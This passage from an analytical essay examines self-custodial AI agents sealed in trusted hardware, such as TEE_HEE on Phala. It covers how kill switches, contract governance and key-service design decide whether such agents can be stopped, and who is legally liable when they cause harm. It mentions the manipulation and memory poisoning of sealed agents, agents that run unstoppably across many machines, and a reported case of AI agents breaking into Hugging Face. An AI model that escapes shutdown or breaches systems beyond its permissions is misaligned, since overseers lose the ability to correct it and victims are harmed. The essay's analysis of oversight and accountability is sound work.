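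This arrangement makes code changes public, which is clearly better than relying on a developer's promise not to interfere. The agent is independent of any single developer, but the people who approve new versions could together approve one that gives them the key. How much that matters depends on how many of them must agree and how much warning they must give.

Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* describes every change of authorisation as passing through both a group signature and a timelock, but Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* treats both as optional. In the simplest setup, which Phala considers suitable for development and testing, a single account can change the rules immediately. An outsider therefore can't infer much from an agent's use of dstack and has to look up who controls its contract. A timelock gives people who have entrusted money to the agent time to withdraw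 it before a bad update takes effect, but it also delays, by the same amount, the repair of a flaw that a thief is already exploiting.

### Moving an agent between machines

Conventional TEEs encrypt a program's stored data with a key tied to one chip, so the data is lost if the chip fails. Phala's key service instead derives the key from a root secret and the application's registered identity, and any authorised machine running approved code can obtain it. In the invented example, this would keep the 94 ETH from being stranded. The owner could unplug the machine after three days, get approval for a recovery version of the program, and run it on another machine to collect the funds.

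The same feature makes unplugging the machine less effective as a kill switch, because anyone the contract allows to run the agent could restart it on another machine. Phala presents this as a benefit, "censorship resistance", and it may well be one for a service that a hostile government wants to shut down.

How hard the key service is to shut down depends on how it stores the root secret. Phala describes a simple version in which every node has a full copy. The service survives as long as one node does, but a single compromised node gives the secret away. In the alternative, the service splits the secret among *n* nodes so that any *t* of them can use it together. A thief then has to compromise *t* nodes, and someone who wants to stop the service has to disable

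*n* − *t* + 1

of them. With five nodes and a threshold of three, both tasks take three nodes. Lowering the threshold to two raises the number needed for a shutdown to four, but a thief now needs only two. For a fixed number of nodes, each step that makes the service harder to stop makes the secret easier to steal. And stopping the service wouldn't stop an agent that already had its keys in memory. It would only prevent the agent from starting again somewhere else.

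When an agent runs on many machines, the practical off switch is the contract. The people who govern the contract can withdraw approval so that no new machine receives the keys. In the original prototype, they could also name a program that does nothing as the current version, and every machine would then load it unless its operator was feeding it an outdated view of the blockchain. This kind of kill switch fits well with verifiable autonomy because anyone can see who holds it and whether they have used it. If the creators give up the power to change the contract, they lose this switch, and an agent running on enough machines starts to resemble the survey's unstoppable agent.

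### Sealing in an unreliable model

Hu and colleagues doubt that a language model belongs inside such a structure. They held semi-structured interviews with experts, founders and developers to find out why people prefer these agents to ordinary ones. The main attractions were decentralisation, privacy, resistance to censorship and community ownership. Supporters hope that agents free from human manipulation could manage investments or help run online organisations with less error and corruption than people do. Other interviewees worried about unpredictable behaviour and who would be accountable for it.

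The dilemma arises because language models make mistakes, invent facts and respond too readily to small nudges. Sealing a model shuts out the operator, who might have corrected its errors, but strangers can still reach it through the messages it reads. Hu and colleagues also point out that attackers can plant false information in an agent's memory. If the agent makes bad decisions or is hacked, sealing it may increase the harm, especially without a kill switch. The researchers recommend flexible fail-safes and note that "trustless" systems often just move trust from people to code, hardware or governance.

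This objection is sound, though it rests on the known faults of language models more than on the interviews. The interviews are useful evidence of what attracts people to sealed agents, but they can't show how often such agents go wrong. The study's claim that Truth Terminal manages its own wallet is also wrong.

Hu and colleagues observe that a company hosting a language model has a kill switch over every agent that depends on it, because it can close the agent's account. TEE_HEE's reliance on OpenRouter weakened the proof of its independence, but it also gave one more party the means to silence it. Models with openly published weights remove this safeguard.

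The TEE_HEE post, which appeared before the study, offers a partial answer in its short passage on safety. The creators could stop the agent at any time and would regain its X account within a week, so no posting error had to be permanent. That is probably enough for an agent whose worst likely mistake is an offensive post, but not for one with a large wallet, which it could empty within minutes of launch. The creators also chose these safeguards for this one agent. Someone else could remove the seven-day release from the published code and run the result on many machines, with an equally valid attestation.

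## Who is responsible when no one controls the agent

Suppose someone removes the seven-day release from TEE_HEE's code and launches the modified agent with 100 ETH, and it defrauds people. A court can't imprison a program, so the victims need a person or company to pursue. Financial regulators look for the operator, the person who runs a service and so carries its legal duties. In their survey, Miller and his co-authors ask who that would be when an agent funds, deploys and runs services on somebody's behalf.

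### From money transmitters to agents

The American rules start with guidance from FinCEN (2013), the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. FinCEN distinguishes users, who obtain virtual currency to buy goods or services, from exchangers, who trade it as a business, and administrators, who issue a currency as a business and can withdraw it from circulation. Users have no special duties. Exchangers and administrators generally count as money transmitters, which must register, keep records and file reports.

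By these definitions, an agent that spends its own ether on hosting looks like a user. If it takes ether from one stranger and passes it to another, it acts like a money transmitter. But FinCEN's categories cover only persons, and a program isn't legally a person. The rules are also hard to enforce in practice, according to the survey. Regulators have mostly applied them where people convert ordinary money to cryptocurrency or back, and an agent that pays other agents from its own wallet never has to make that conversion.

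In 2019 FinCEN classified cryptocurrency mixers as money transmitters, which are regulated businesses. A mixer pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't match withdrawals to deposits. The classification excludes people who only supply mixing software. That distinction between running a service and supplying software is hard to apply to a smart contract that runs by itself once published, and harder still to an agent that nobody directs. The survey leaves its question open, and Miller has made no known statement of his own on who should be responsible for a self-custodial agent.

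### The Tornado Cash cases

Tornado Cash is a mixer built from smart contracts on Ethereum. Two of its three founders have stood trial, and both argued that they couldn't control what people did with it.

A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. According to the court's summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (Rechtspraak, 2024), criminals had laundered about $2.2 billion in ether through the mixer Tornado Cash. Pertsev said the technology made it impossible for him to prevent this. The court answered that the mixer worked the way he and his co-founders had designed it, and that he should have built in a way to act against abuse if he wanted one. He also knew about the abuse, since he was active in chat groups that discussed stolen ether going into Tornado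 Cash, and he kept developing the mixer until his arrest.

Pertsev is appealing. *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that sides with him, reports that the appeal had no hearing date when a panel discussed it at Dutch Blockchain Week 2026. The moderator hoped for 2027. Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, asked the audience whether someone who can't change a piece of code should be responsible "in eternity" for what others do with it. That is a fair worry about a programmer who publishes code and then stops working on it, but it is less persuasive for Pertsev, who kept improving the mixer for three years.

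In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to operate a money transmitting business. The business moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*. The jurors couldn't agree on the money laundering and sanctions evasion charges. A retrial on those two counts is due to start on 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026), and as of late August 2026 the judge had not ruled on Storm's motion for acquittal. His lawyers maintain that he wrote open-source software and had no control over it after deployment, according to Stocktwits' *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*.

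The survey describes both prosecutions as based on maintaining a service, not on writing immutable contracts. That description fits Storm's conviction better than Pertsev's. The Dutch court applied money laundering law, not FinCEN's categories, and it held against Pertsev that he had left out any means of intervening. The Dutch reasoning is therefore more worrying for anyone planning to launch an agent with no off switch. But it comes from a single lower court whose judgment is under appeal, and both founders did much more than launch something and leave.

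Another case concerned the contracts themselves. Six users sued the US Treasury over its sanctions on Tornado Cash, and the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024). The sanctions law lets the Treasury block "property", and the judges held that immutable smart contracts are not property because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them, as Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) explains. The users had sued only over the contracts nobody could change, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024), although Tornado Cash also had changeable ones.

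This ruling doesn't bear much on whether an agent can own its wallet. Unlike these contracts, a wallet lets whoever has the key exclude everyone else, and TEE_HEE's creators base their idea of property on that power. But the court treated the power to exclude as necessary for property, not as enough to make someone an owner, and the case wasn't about whether software can own things. The ether in a self-custodial agent's wallet probably still legally belongs to a person who can no longer spend it. The ruling matters more for contracts an agent leaves behind, such as the pyramid scheme that Marino and Juels imagine. If nobody can change that contract, the Treasury would struggle to sanction it as property. Whoever deployed it could still be liable, just as Storm was convicted less than a year after the contracts escaped sanctions.

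### Five candidates

If the modified agent with 100 ETH set up such a pyramid scheme, the deployer would seem the most responsible, because they chose the prompt, supplied the money, and launched the agent in a form that nobody could recall. They had full control until launch, when they lost all of it. How much they could foresee depends on the instructions. Fraud is a much more predictable result of telling an agent to get rich by any means than of telling it to post a poem every half hour. The deployer's gain may be hard to find, because they can't withdraw from the wallet. But they may hold a token that rises in price with the agent's fame, or have written a regular payment to themselves into the code, where a careful reader could find it.

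TEE_HEE's creators wrote most of the code and could foresee that people would copy a public experiment. But they had no say in how it was copied, and they gain nothing from this copy. If they had to pay, publishing any agent code would become dangerous. A developer who keeps maintaining the software while knowing that criminals rely on it is in a worse position, which is roughly what the Dutch court held against Pertsev.

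A host can cut the power to its machine but may have no idea what the agent is doing until someone complains. A host that keeps the agent running after a credible complaint is knowingly taking rent from a fraud it could interrupt. Hosts have a possible defence in a recent Supreme Court ruling that the internet provider Cox was not liable for customers who used its service to pirate music. Storm's lawyers have cited the same ruling, but a copyright case may not help much against a fraud charge.

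A company that supplies the language model usually knows more, because it can read the agent's queries unless the model also runs in a TEE. In principle it could notice the agent planning the scheme. It can also close the account, and it earns a fee on every query. None of this applies to the developer of a model with published weights.

The fifth candidate is someone with a recovery power, but no one has that power over this agent because the deployer removed the release. If the release had stayed in place, an administrator would have had to explain any failure to step in after the first week.

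Profit is a poor guide to which of these candidates is responsible. Tornado Cash relied on relayers, outside services that earned fees for helping users withdraw privately. The Block reports that, according to court documents, one relayer in 2022 was Chainalysis, the analytics firm that helped the government build its case against Storm. Storm calls this a double standard. It is at least an example of a participant earning money from a service without being treated as its operator.

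### Two new laws and a lawsuit

California's AB 316 bars people who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending themselves in a civil suit by claiming that it caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts. Its text, California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, still lets them dispute causation and foreseeability. They may also point to other people's share of the fault, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had more familiar products in mind than self-custodial agents. Her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) cites cases of AI coaxing children into self-harm.

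AB 316 still fits self-custodial agents well. TEE_HEE's creators went to great lengths to prove that their agent acted without them, but that proof would not excuse them in a Californian court. The law only removes a defence, though, so victims still need grounds for a claim, such as negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the state already makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. A deployer might reply that the agent was no longer theirs to manage. The victims' best answer is that the deployer was careless in launching the agent, while it was still theirs to manage.

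The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. It would do little for the victims of a pyramid scheme, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which might well include an experiment like TEE_HEE.

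Both laws work only if someone can find a defendant. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, their developer was identifiable. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The allegation remains unproven, but OpenAI has records and money that a court can reach. AB 316 may also stop OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, although the statute refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and lawyers could dispute how that applies when the state sues.

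Victims of an anonymous deployer may have only an Ethereum address to identify the deployer. They would probably turn to whoever they can find, such as the hosting company or the model provider, even though these businesses foresaw less of the harm and made fewer of the choices that led to it than the deployer did.

### Whether a kill switch makes its holder liable

A cautious developer might conclude from this that it is safest to keep no control over the agent. They could then say they had no way to intervene, instead of being accused of failing to use a kill switch. The EU directive adds to this incentive because it normally lets manufacturers escape liability for defects that arise after a product goes on sale, but not when the cause is an update, or a missing safety update, that was within their control.

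American lawmakers have considered more direct legal protection for developers who lack control. The U.S. Congress' *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026* (2026) would clarify how money transmission laws treat "non-controlling" developers, who don't have the legal right or unilateral ability to move other people's funds, according to CryptoSlate's *Why writing open-source code is suddenly an existential risk*. DeFi Education Fund's *Myths vs. Facts* calls the protection a "must-have" for the crypto industry. The National Sheriffs' Association objects in its *NSA Letter to Senate on CLARITY Act* (2026) that the exemption would cover mixers and similar services. The Senate failed to advance the larger bill containing the exemption, the Clarity Act, in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The Clarity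 Act was still pending in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026).

But if CryptoSlate's description is right, most safeguards would pass this test. Neither cutting the power nor capping spending moves anyone's funds. If several administrators have to sign together, none of them can move money alone. The risky design is a timelock that eventually gives one person the key, at least if the wallet contains other people's money. The exemption covers financial registration and reporting, so it wouldn't protect a developer from a fraud victim's lawsuit.

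The Dutch court's reasoning creates the opposite incentive, because the court treated the lack of a safeguard as the founders' own choice. Negligence law can work the same way, since launching something dangerous with no means of stopping it may itself be careless. Developers therefore have a real incentive to give up control to avoid financial regulation, but a much weaker one to do so to avoid liability for harm to victims. Lawmakers could weaken the incentive further by treating developers who gave up the ability to shut down their agents at least as strictly as those who kept it.

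### The responsibility gap

There is also a moral argument that nobody is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which we can't fairly hold anyone responsible, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can sufficiently predict or control what they do. For a self-custodial agent the argument would go like this:

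1. People are responsible only for what they control.
2. Once the enclave has changed the passwords, no one controls the agent.
3. Therefore no one is responsible for what the agent does next.

The problem with the first premise is that it doesn't specify when the control has to exist. A man who is too drunk to steer has no real control when he hits a pedestrian, but we blame him because he had control earlier and chose to drink and drive. The deployer of a self-custodial agent also had control earlier, and used it to make later control impossible. Matthias was worried about people who lose control as a side effect of using machines that learn, whereas the selling point of a self-custodial agent is that its deployer gives up control.

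Attestation makes it unusually easy to prove that someone chose to give up control of an agent, at least if the code is public and shows whether the agent had a cap or a release date. A deployer could hardly claim afterwards that the lack of an off switch was an oversight. However, the signatures in an attestation quote lead back to Intel, so they don't show who launched the agent.

Some of the gap still remains. A drunk driver knows what sort of accident he is risking, but a deployer who gives an agent a harmless task may not foresee what it does two years later, after a stranger has sent it a manipulative message. It seems fair to blame the deployer for harm from failures already seen in language models, such as falling for tricks and spreading falsehoods. Blaming the deployer for a new kind of harm is harder to justify, though the more money and ability the agent had at launch, the less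 sympathy its deployer deserves. When an agent escapes its sandbox, nobody knowingly gave up control, so the charge has to be that the developer was careless, as California alleges against OpenAI.

Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can owe money for a defective product even if it did nothing morally wrong, so people harmed by the product can receive compensation before anyone settles who is to blame.

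### The TEE token

TEE_HEE produced a difficult case on its first day. Its creators announced the agent at 4:11 p.m. Pacific time on 29 October 2024, and at 4:45 someone created a token called TEE on Ethereum, according to Phala's timeline. Within six hours the token's total valuation approached $50 million. It then fell to about $20 million, leaving many buyers with losses, as ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024) reports. The agent's profile on X disclaimed any connection with tokens.

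Some people doubted the disclaimer. The agent's first post included its wallet address, and an X user cited by ChainCatcher found that the first address to send it money had also bought the token very early. The creators' post about the agent used a picture from an earlier AI token, so they clearly knew about this market. None of this shows that they launched TEE or profited from it.

Phala replied that the attestation makes it easy to verify that the agent has no link to the token. At most, the attestation can verify this for the agent. It can't show what a human did with a private wallet on another computer. The case for the creators' innocence therefore rests on their word and the lack of evidence against them, as it would for anyone else.

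Assuming the disclaimer is true, whoever launched the token is most responsible for the buyers' losses, followed by the early buyers who promoted it. The agent's creators could have foreseen that someone would launch one, given what had happened with Truth Terminal. But it would be wrong to blame them for giving up control, because keeping the password wouldn't have let them stop a stranger from issuing a token. The principle that people answer for control they knowingly gave up applies only to harm that the control could have prevented. If the agent had started promoting TEE, its creators would have been much more responsible, because they had given up the power to delete its posts.

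### Making the agent a legal person

One proposal for closing the gap is to give the software itself legal personality, as companies have. The survey cites Frommelt's review of such proposals for blockchain systems and suggests they may extend to agents. A legal person can own property and be sued, so the software would own the ether in the wallet, and victims could sue it even if they never found the deployer.

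The main objection to legal personality is that it would shield the people who launch agents. Victims might have little to claim beyond the agent's own assets. If an agent with 100 ETH caused losses of 300 ETH, its assets would cover only a third of them, and the deployer, as a separate legal person, could keep any profit made elsewhere. Companies shield their owners too, but a court can order directors to pay a company's debts from its bank account, and nobody can enforce such an order against a self-custodial agent.

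Frommelt also discusses programmable arbitration, which could make compensation easier to collect. For example, a deployer could place 50 ETH in a smart contract that pays victims whenever an agreed arbitrator finds against the agent. Such a deposit wouldn't undermine verifiable autonomy. But the deployers most likely to cause harm are the least likely to volunteer a deposit, and a legal requirement would be hard to enforce against anonymous deployers. Miller has taken no known position on legal personality for agents. If lawmakers adopt it, they would do better to hold the agent liable alongside the deployer than to release the deployer from liability.
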